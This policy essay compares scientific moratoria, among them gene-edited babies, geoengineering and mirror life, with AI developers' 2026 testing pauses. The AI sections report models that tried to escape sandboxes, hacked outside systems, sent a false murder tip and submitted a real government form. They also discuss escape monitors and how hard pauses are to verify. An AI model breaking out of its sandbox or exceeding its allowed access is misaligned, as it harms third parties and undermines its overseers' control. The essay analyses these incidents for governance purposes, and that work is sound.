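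In January 2013, 40 researchers ended the voluntary moratorium on H5N1 avian flu transmission research, saying that several governments had decided the conditions under which it could proceed. They told colleagues in the United States, and those abroad with American funding, to wait until the US government had done the same. The government published its funding rules the next month.

This pause also seems to have held. Few laboratories had the virus and the sealed rooms needed to work on it. The researchers mostly knew one another, and they needed public grants and a respectable journal to get any credit, so a secret experiment would have been nearly worthless to them. The pause's weakness was that the people who wanted to run the experiments decided when it was safe to resume. Critics who thought nobody should ever run them had no vote. Under the 2026 American policy, such experiments would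 probably be ineligible for federal money.

### Gene-edited babies

Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to all its descendants, whereas changes to the genes of a patient's blood or liver cells normally end with the patient. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. No one signed a commitment to follow the declaration or was responsible for checking compliance.

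In November 2018, just after a journalist found his trial in a Chinese register, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui revealed that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Several scientists abroad had known of his plans, but none had made them public. One reason for the outrage was that the editing tool he used, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA and has caused large unintended changes in human embryos, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome (Hunt, 2026, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*). A court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and he has since been freed.

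The breach became public only after the girls were born, when no penalty could undo it. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, Berg among them, proposed a firmer arrangement in which each government would commit not to allow such pregnancies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country that wanted to allow them would announce its plan, wait perhaps two years while others responded, and show that its own society broadly agreed. Governments never adopted the scheme. In May 2025, three societies representing gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year moratorium.

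Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, that were considering pregnancies with gene-edited embryos in 2025. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that the company aims to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

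Hunt counts 70 countries whose laws prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Since 2015, the US Congress has used its budget laws to stop the FDA from considering applications to do this. Undark reports fears that companies will campaign to remove this restriction or offer their services in a country with looser rules.

The technology is also improving. Two recent studies edited human embryos with base editing, a newer method that changes a single letter of DNA. Amander Clark, a reproductive biologist in Los Angeles who took no part in the work, told Hunt that she had thought the idea unworkable six years ago but that it now seems possible. Serious obstacles remain, but laboratories can work towards the safety condition set in 2015. Broad social agreement is much harder to measure, and a company with paying customers has a strong incentive to claim that it exists.

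### The proposed agreement on solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most often by spraying particles into the stratosphere. Members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a non-binding moratorium on climate geoengineering in 2010. The moratorium exempts small-scale research, and the United States has never joined the convention.

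More than 60 scholars launched a campaign for something stricter in January 2022. One of them was the geographer Mike Hulme, who describes the launch in *International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering* and edited the journal that published the case for it. Biermann, Oomen and colleagues, in *Solar geoengineering*, proposed that governments make five commitments:

1. to stop their national funding agencies from supporting the development of the technology, at home or through international institutions
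2. to ban outdoor experiments in areas they control
3. to refuse patents on it, including on supporting equipment such as aircraft converted to spray particles
4. not to deploy it, even if somebody else has developed it
5. to oppose making it a policy option in international institutions, including in assessments by the UN's climate science panel

Ordinary climate research would continue, and the agreement might exempt local measures such as making surfaces more reflective. Biermann and colleagues leave open whether the agreement should be permanent or temporary. Unlike the pauses of 1974 and 2012, it has no stated condition for resuming work.

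The fifth commitment is the hardest to defend because governments rely on the climate panel to find out whether an idea would work. A government that objects in advance to treating geoengineering as an option may keep other governments from learning why it is a bad idea.

#### The argument, premise by premise

The first argument is that nobody could control the technology fairly. Somebody would have to decide where to spray, how much to cool the planet, for how long, and who should pay for any damage. Every country would feel the effects, and the poorest would be least able to cope with a mistake. Biermann and colleagues therefore think poor countries would need enforceable control, including a collective veto, not just consultation.

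"Solar geoengineering: The case for an international non-use agreement" argues that no existing institution could govern the technology's use fairly and effectively. The UN General Assembly cannot enforce its decisions, and the Security Council could never act against any of the five countries with a veto. The United States or Russia would be unlikely to accept a system that gave each country one vote. In 2019 the United States, Brazil and Saudi Arabia blocked a proposal for the UN's environment programme just to assess geoengineering.

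This premise is persuasive about the world as it is, but the alternative fails the same standard. Nobody gave the poorest countries a veto over the emissions that are warming the planet, and institutions too weak to control geoengineering may also be too weak to stop it. Biermann and colleagues answer the second point by arguing that their agreement would not need every country. A broad group could deny the technology funding and respectability, and it is easier to agree not to use it than to agree on a global temperature. But some methods look cheap enough for a few countries to use alone, and a non-use agreement among the others would not stop them.

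The next premise is that research makes deployment more likely. Biermann and colleagues worry that research programmes turn a speculative idea into a normal option, and that the people and equipment involved then become hard to remove. They also expect oil companies to use the prospect of cheap cooling as an excuse for delay. Biermann says in Utrecht University's *Global coalition of leading scientists calls for International Non-Use Agreement* that research will "simply delay and derail current global climate policies".

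That is a prediction, and research has sometimes had the opposite effect. Between 1993 and 2009, scientists fertilised patches of ocean with iron in about a dozen experiments, to grow algae that would absorb carbon dioxide. The algae grew, but there was little evidence that much of the carbon stayed in the deep ocean, and enthusiasm for the idea faded. Biermann and colleagues cite the international restrictions on ocean fertilisation as a precedent for their own proposal, but those restrictions made an exception for legitimate scientific research.

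They conclude from these premises that outdoor tests should stop. The tests themselves pose little physical danger. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a July 2026 briefing from the British parliament's science office, puts small experiments at between one kilogram and one ton of material. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the world by about half a degree for a few years. A one-ton test would use about a fifteen-millionth as much material. The case for banning such a test must therefore rest on what it might lead to, which was also the main worry of SCoPEx's opponents in Sweden.

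Opponents add that small tests cannot show how geoengineering would affect the climate. The campaigner Mary Church argues in *Recenti sviluppi della geoingegneria evidenziano i pericoli della normalizzazione* (2026) that researchers could find this out only by using it at full scale, across the whole Earth, for years. If she is right, no research done before deployment could show that geoengineering is safe enough to use.

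#### Why other scientists want the research

Supporters of research think the world will probably miss its climate targets and might then need a way to limit the damage while it cuts emissions. In February 2023 more than 60 scientists, among them the climatologist James Hansen, published an open letter supporting research, including small field experiments. Many supporters oppose deploying anything now. They argue that a government facing deadly heat may spray particles even if no one has studied them, and that doing so without research would be more dangerous.

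Dakota Gruener runs Reflective, a non-profit that promotes such research. Interviewed in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026), she discussed gaps in current knowledge, including a factor-of-two disagreement about basic particle physics. A small release might help settle a question like that, though it could not show how the monsoon would respond. Roberts gives another reason for urgency, which is that pollution from burning fossil fuels already hides about half a degree of warming that will reappear as the air gets cleaner.

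The two sides disagree mainly about how much research raises the chance of use and how much it reduces the harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody deploys the technology without more research. If research raises this to 15% but halves the harm, the expected harm falls by a quarter (0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, compared with 0.10). If research halves the harm but raises the chance to 30%, the expected harm rises by half. This calculation leaves out any good that deployment might do and any damage from governments cutting emissions more slowly. Nobody has measured any of these effects, so both sides rely largely on their judgement of how politicians behave.

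The argument against deployment is therefore stronger than the argument against small experiments. Several governments hold roughly that position. Church reports that in April 2026 the EU's member states called for a moratorium on deployment, which is less than she wants. There is no treaty on non-use, but she reports that African environment ministers and a growing number of Pacific island states favour non-use. In May the UN's environment programme found that the evidence does not support geoengineering as a climate solution, but asked for more research. According to POST, Britain opposes deployment and is paying for five small outdoor experiments.

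#### Companies outside the agreement

Private companies are already pursuing geoengineering. Make Sunsets, a Californian company, began releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Mexico and the United States in 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. Mexico responded by announcing a ban. LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* reports that the company has launched 213 balloons, too few to have any measurable effect on the climate. It also reports that Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, has raised $60 million, and that even scientists who support the research are worried about unaccountable private funding.

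POST estimates that the field received about $340 million between 2007 and 2025, half of it from public sources. A single company's fundraising therefore equals more than a third of that public funding.

The agreement would cover a company's outdoor tests inside a member country. It would also deny patents there, which would matter to investors who hope to own the technology. But a company could work from a country that had not joined. The first of the five commitments, a boycott by public funders, has little effect on a firm that doesn't seek public money. It could even leave the research to such firms, which have less reason to publish what they find.

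### The anti-satellite pledge

A missile that hits a satellite can leave thousands of fragments in orbit, each moving fast enough to wreck another spacecraft. The United States, Russia, China and India have all tested missiles against satellites. China's 2007 test produced 3,536 trackable fragments. Nearly four-fifths of them were still in orbit in late 2023, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Space Companies Join Movement to Stop Debris-Producing ASAT Tests*.

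In April 2022, five months after a Russian anti-satellite missile test, Vice President Kamala Harris promised that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of this kind. Other countries made the same promise, and in December 155 members of the UN General Assembly voted for a non-binding resolution supporting it. Nine voted against, including China and Russia, and India abstained. By November 2023, 36 countries had followed the United States, and 26 space companies had backed the pledge. The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space* gives a total of 38 countries in August 2026, so the number has almost stopped growing.

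The members gave up very little. The pledge covers only missiles launched from Earth that destroy their target, so a country can still fire one at an empty point in space. The United States already knew that its missiles worked, and most of the other members had never had such a weapon. In return, they all get less debris in orbit. A breach would be hard to hide because ground-based radars would detect the debris.

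No member appears to have broken the pledge, and Russia's November 2021 test still seems to be the most recent of its kind. But the arms race has moved to weapons the pledge does not cover. CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon* reports that China tested one in orbit in October 2026, apparently without creating a debris field. President Trump replied that the United States was testing "a lot of things in space" too. His air force secretary had confirmed in September that American weapons were already in orbit.

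Such weapons are much harder to monitor than debris. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026), Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which promotes peaceful uses of space, says that outsiders can generally see where a satellite is but not what it can do. A satellite with a robotic arm can tow away a dead spacecraft or disable a working one. China and Russia have proposed a treaty against weapons in orbit. Common Dreams' *Accusing China of Weapon Test* explains that the United States rejects it partly because nobody could verify compliance. The pledge's members limited their promise to something everybody could see, which made it credible but left out the newer weapons.

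### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known organisms build proteins from left-handed parts and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Nobody can make one yet, but Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, expects that it might become possible in 10 to 30 years.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by molecular shape, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. It could then spread through many ecosystems and cause fatal infections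 in people, animals and plants. Most of the scientists initially doubted that the risks were serious, and some had hoped to build such an organism themselves.

Scientists could design a mirror bacterium to need a nutrient found only in laboratories. That might prevent some accidents, but anyone who had the bacterium could remove the safeguard fairly easily. The benefits of making mirror bacteria are probably small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules, including possible drugs, without a living cell.

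Adamala and colleagues recommend that nobody create mirror life unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They want funders to refuse to support efforts to create it. They also want nobody to make a complete set of mirror genes or mirror proteins, because either would make a mirror organism much easier to create. Their proposal would let work on single mirror molecules continue.

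Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, held for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. Two of the 38 scientists wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of nobody still trying to create mirror life. The EU, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019, according to BBC Science Focus. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have since said they will not pay for such work.

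It was fairly easy for scientists to stop working toward mirror life because they could not yet create it. Stopping will be harder once they can. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that there would be few reliable warning signs and that it might be too late to contain mirror life once someone first creates it. They want the United States to work with China on joint restraint, and to promise never to develop mirror life even if it suspects somebody else of doing so. A country has little to gain by matching a rival's mirror bacterium, because the one it made would threaten its own population as much as anybody's.

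Some people would rather develop rules alongside the science than begin with a ban. Participants discussed how to do this for mirror life at a Washington meeting in October 2025, which Vogel describes in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*. They set aside the question of whether work on mirror life should ever happen. Their approach suits a technology that gives people time to learn from small failures. Kalra and colleagues doubt that mirror life would give people that time, and if they are right about the warning signs, rules that adapt to events would come too late to prevent the most serious harm.

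So far the restraint depends on statements and funders' policies. AMR.Solutions' *The threat of mirror bacteria* (2025) describes how the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up to address the risk, was still working towards a global agreement at the end of 2025. In October 2026 The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* was still calling for global rules and for suppliers to screen orders of synthetic DNA. Screening could at least help someone detect an attempt before it succeeded.

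### What went with compliance

The patterns below are only suggestive, because six cases picked for being well known cannot prove what makes people keep such promises. Several of the possible causes occur together, and a breach that nobody noticed would look like compliance. Two of the cases have not had a real test, because the geoengineering agreement does not exist yet and nobody can build mirror life yet.

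| Case | Who could do it | How a breach would show | Gain from breaking it | Condition for resuming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 gene-splicing pause | A growing number of laboratories | Publication or gossip | Scientific credit | Better knowledge of hazards, or containment | No known breach |
| 2012 bird flu pause | A few high-security laboratories | Publication | Scientific credit | 60 days, then national rules | No known breach |
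| Gene-edited babies | Skilled researchers with access to a fertility clinic | Often only after a birth | Fame, paying parents | Safety and broad agreement | Broken by 2018 |
| Solar geoengineering | A few states at full scale, almost anyone with a balloon | Easy to see at full scale, hard for small releases | Growing, with private investment | None | No agreement yet |
| Anti-satellite pledge | Four countries so far | Trackable debris | Small, since other tests remain allowed | None | No known breach by a member |
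| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Possibly too late | Low for most people | Convincing evidence of safety | Untested |

Conditions favoured compliance most for the bird flu pause and least for the restraint on gene-edited babies. Embryo editing could be hidden in a clinic, and He Jiankui expected it to make him famous. Chinese rules already prohibited what he did, but they didn't stop him.

Whether others can see a breach seems to matter even when nobody has the power to punish it. The anti-satellite pledge has no penalties, but a country that broke it would leave evidence in orbit for years. The treaty banning biological weapons has been legally binding since 1975, but breaches are harder to see because a germ laboratory looks much the same whether it makes vaccines or weapons. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining.

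A less flattering explanation for the successes is that people keep promises when they have to give up little. The gene-splicing scientists waited seven months, the flu researchers waited a year, and the pledge's members gave up one type of test that most of them had never run. Agreements like these are easier to keep partly because they protect less. A geoengineering agreement would require companies as well as scientists to give up much more.

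A moratorium with a condition for resuming is probably easier to join, since people can agree to wait without agreeing that the work is wrong for ever. Genome editing had such a condition, but the breach still happened. It also matters who decides when the condition has been met. The flu researchers decided for themselves, and embryo-editing companies would like to supply the evidence for resuming themselves. The 2019 genome-editing proposal would have required a country to announce its intention to proceed and then wait, giving opponents about two years to object before the first pregnancy.

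## Pauses and non-use commitments by AI developers

AI developers stopped several kinds of experiment in 2026, but each company decided alone what to stop and when to start again. Their joint statements are mostly about controls, audits and preparing for a slowdown that might be needed later.

### What the companies stopped

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began searching its records. It also paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The pause covered the higher-risk tasks given to unreleased models and lasted several weeks.

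By 31 August, Anthropic was running its own cyber evaluations again. It had added software that spots a model trying to escape, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, and it had moved the riskiest tests to stronger sandboxes. Outside testing firms had also resumed, under new rules. For example, before the real runs they should have the model try to break out of its sandbox under close supervision and with no internet connection. Most of the training had restarted too, but some tasks were still waiting for human review, and others for a better version of the detection software.

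These conditions are more useful than a fixed date because they address what went wrong. But Anthropic both wrote them and judged whether it had met them, and its internal checks had failed before. In April it had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the tasks. It also found that staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in use for longer.

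The July halt covered hacking tests, although other tests also gave models internet access. Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent its false murder tip five days before the halt, in a test unrelated to hacking. In October Anthropic extended its restrictions by suspending live internet access in all internal evaluations. The suspension will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others.

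The wider scope makes sense because a practice copy of a website gives little protection if the model can still reach the real one. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an unreleased model that submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

"Reliable" is a vague condition, though. Anthropic tested its new blocking tools on the cases it had already found, and they stopped every one. That is a fairly easy test, because the tools also have to stop behaviour nobody has seen yet.

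OpenAI delayed some training runs after the Hugging Face intrusion and quarantined the prototype mainly responsible, but quarantining one model does not stop a company from running the same test on the next one.

| Pause | Scope | Duration | Condition for resuming | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber evaluations, July | All hacking tests | Less than six weeks | Better monitoring and isolation | None announced |
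| Anthropic's training, summer | Higher-risk tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | Review by staff or better detection software | None announced |
| Anthropic's live internet access, October | All internal evaluations | No fixed end | Anthropic finds its safeguards reliable | METR's staff could observe |
| OpenAI's prototype | One model | Still closed to outside investigators in August | OpenAI's decision | Investigators could read its records but not run it |

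### Could anyone tell if a pause ended early?

In July, outsiders probably could not have verified that Anthropic had halted its tests. The public learned of the halt a week after it began, and learned on 31 August that it was over. Anthropic did not give the date on which it restarted the tests, so outsiders could not check whether the safety work that was supposed to come first had done so. A contractor such as Irregular would know about the tests it ran, but not about those Anthropic ran internally.

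Unlike an anti-satellite missile test, a hacking test leaves no evidence visible to outsiders unless something goes wrong, and even then the victim may not notice.

The October suspension is easier to check because METR's embedded evaluators might notice if a team quietly restored internet access. They could then publish a warning.

Any developer could make its pauses easier to check by announcing which tests it has stopped and what must change before they resume. An outsider could then confirm the change before testing restarts. These steps would require few resources and would not reveal how the model works.

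### Promises to stop a dangerous model

Developers had also promised to stop under certain conditions. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks become "intolerable". If they could not reduce the risks enough, they would not develop or deploy the model, according to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*. Each company chose its own thresholds.

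In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures had not kept up with its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Under its new policy, it would delay development only if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone made little sense while competitors continued.

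Kaplan has a point, since a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But if every developer adopted Anthropic's new condition, only the leader would have to stop, and in a close race each company could plausibly believe another was ahead.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also depends on what rivals do. It lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI confirms the danger has grown and announces the change. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development if a model reaches the highest danger level, "Critical", before the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI would write those safeguards itself, so it would largely control how long the halt lasted.

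All these promises concern training or releasing a model, so a company could keep every one of them and still run a test like the ones in July.

### Three joint texts

None of the three joint texts of 2026 appears to forbid a specific kind of experiment.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House agreement of 29 September, which is called both the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its wording. In the passage most relevant to the summer's incidents, each company promises to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

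Every company whose models had broken into an outside system would have failed to meet that standard. But the standard sets a required result and lets each company choose its tests. A developer may still switch off a model's safeguards and connect the model to the open internet as long as it does nothing unintended, and the developer cannot know beforehand whether it will.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, argues that the FTC could still punish a company that breaks a public commitment. A promise to run no live-internet hacking tests before a certain date would be much easier to enforce than a promise of "robust" controls, because it would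 be hard to prove that a company's controls were not robust.

The second text, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from the companies' employees. It appeared in late July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. One copy lists 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the total soon passed 1,200. The signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" that research.

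In an open letter, employees at AI companies asked the government to prepare ways of slowing AI development later. As the newsletter writer thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, people could support this without agreeing that it was already time to slow down. Some coverage overstated the request. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development.

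That wording attracted signatories with very different views. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis, although he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the general aim, but neither committed to stopping anything.

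The third text is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signers include ten companies and six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the agreement. Developers promise to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and set up ways to shut them down. Signers also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a shared public collection and to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

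The shutdown promise is the closest to a pause. But a company could keep it by building an off switch, and ABC Color mentions no rule about when to use one. Neither ABC Color nor BetaKit describes a ban on any experiment. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau says he has nothing against the statement, but it will never work without regulators to follow it up.

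The White House agreement and the Paris Call, like the companies' own safety frameworks, may even lead to more risky experiments. Companies that signed the White House agreement must monitor their models' abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. Evaluations under the Paris Call are to focus on similar dangers and on loss of control.

### Calls for a moratorium

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the companies would not. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading developer announced such a pause, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signers, launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

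In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such systems could be built safely and the public strongly supported building them. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. Its conditions resemble those that scientists set for gene-edited babies in 2015, and both leave open who decides when the conditions have been met.

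Both proposals would restrict companies far more than a rule about tests would. Yet the pause proposed in 2023 would have allowed a dangerous hacking test of an existing model, because it applied only to training new models.

### The case against stopping

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, ruled out a pause in September because China would not join one. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had opposed the six-month pause in 2023 for the same reason. This is a strong argument against an American pause in training that China could ignore, but a weaker one against a rule about how to run tests, because a Chinese developer gains little if an American one tests its hacking agent offline. Zhipu's signature in Seoul also suggests that Chinese companies are at least willing to make voluntary promises, although it doesn't show that they would keep one that went against their interests.

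Others point to the benefits that a pause would delay. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that any slowdown in AI would lead to deaths from disease and accidents that AI could have prevented. If a general pause delayed a useful drug by a year, some patients would die waiting for it. Anyone deciding on a pause has to weigh those deaths against the harm that the extra year might prevent, and nobody can measure either well. A halt to hacking tests on the live internet would delay few drugs, unless it also delayed the models that researchers use to find them.

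People can support limits on tests that have already led to break-ins on other people's computers without believing that AI will take over the world. Some experts doubt that it will. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in 2023 that fears of a takeover were "preposterously ridiculous", and he may still be right.

### When restraint pays

Suppose that two developers are each deciding whether to run a risky test. If both hold back, each gets a benefit of 3, because neither falls behind and the public trusts them more. If both run it, each gets 1. If only one runs it, that developer gets 4 and the other gets 0. The benefits to one developer are:

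| Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival runs the test |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Run the test | 4 | 1 |

A developer gains 1 by running the test whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3 if the rival refrains, 1 instead of 0 if the rival runs it). Both therefore run it and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. Trust does not change this, because a developer that is certain its rival will refrain still gains by running the test.

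A penalty can change this. Let d be the chance that someone detects the test and F the penalty, measured in the same units. Running the test then gains a developer 1 − dF, so restraint pays only if:

d × F ≥ 1

At exactly 1, the developer is indifferent. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty must be at least 2. If they catch one in ten, it must be at least 10, which is more than twice the whole benefit of running the test alone. If nobody can detect a breach, no penalty is large enough to deter it.

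Now suppose that running the test alone yields only 2, perhaps because customers dislike the risk or the results give little advantage. A developer that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, which yields 3. If it expects its rival to run the test, it still does better by running it too. Each developer therefore needs assurance that the other will hold back, but neither needs to face a penalty for running the test.

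The assurance does not have to be perfect. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3p on average and running the test is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is at least as good as running the test when p is 50% or more. Public announcements and outside observers might well provide that much confidence.

Live-internet hacking tests probably fit the second version better. A developer can use them to learn how dangerous its model is, but they do little to make the model more capable, and an accident can be embarrassing and expensive. Automated AI research is closer to the first, because a developer that carries on alone might gain a large lead. An agreement to slow that research would need real inspection and penalties.

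The numbers include only the effects on the developers. If running the test were worth more to both companies than holding back, neither would have a reason to make an agreement, however much the test harmed others.

### Competition law

Some developers want to act without waiting for governments. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that he would like labs to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily. The companies in the White House agreement have also promised to meet to set safety standards.

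Competitors that agree to limit what they develop can break antitrust law, even with good motives. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept safety as a reason to suppress competition.

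An agreement to avoid one dangerous kind of test would be easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to slow AI development, because the companies could still compete on everything else. They could ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would object. It would be riskier for rivals to penalize one another for moving too fast. A broader slowdown would probably require Congress to pass an exemption or a government to set the rule itself. In August, Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective" mechanism, which suggests it sees the legal problem too.

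### Detection inside private data centres

A large training run needs huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders have some chance of noticing one. A hacking test is much harder to spot. Satellite pictures and electricity bills would not reveal it, because it may use a tiny share of a data centre and looks from outside like a model doing ordinary work for a customer.

Inspectors would have to look at records. Suppose a developer has promised to run its tests offline, but 10 of its 1,000 runs had internet access. An inspector who checks 100 runs at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 10. In the first version of the example, a penalty of about 1.5 would then be enough to make restraint the developer's better choice.

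That calculation assumes that the developer recorded every run. If a company ran the forbidden test on machines the inspector never sees, the chance of detection would fall close to zero. Inspectors could make this harder by comparing the test records with separate logs of computing use and network traffic, preferably logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. They would also need employees to be able to report a hidden test safely, so the whistleblower channels promised in Paris could be one of the more useful parts of the Call.

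### The cost of not testing

A pause on realistic tests can leave the public less safe. If a developer never tests an agent with internet access, the first people to discover what it can do online may be criminals or their victims. In July, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the added realism of testing with internet access against the risks.

Stored web pages and local copies of tools restore some of the realism, but they cannot reproduce every online service an agent might find useful. Developers should therefore treat offline results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

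In August, Anthropic set conditions for restarting its tests but did not promise to hold back new models until it had run those tests. A pause in testing a new model, like a review board's refusal, should normally delay the model's release unless the developer has strong evidence from safer tests.
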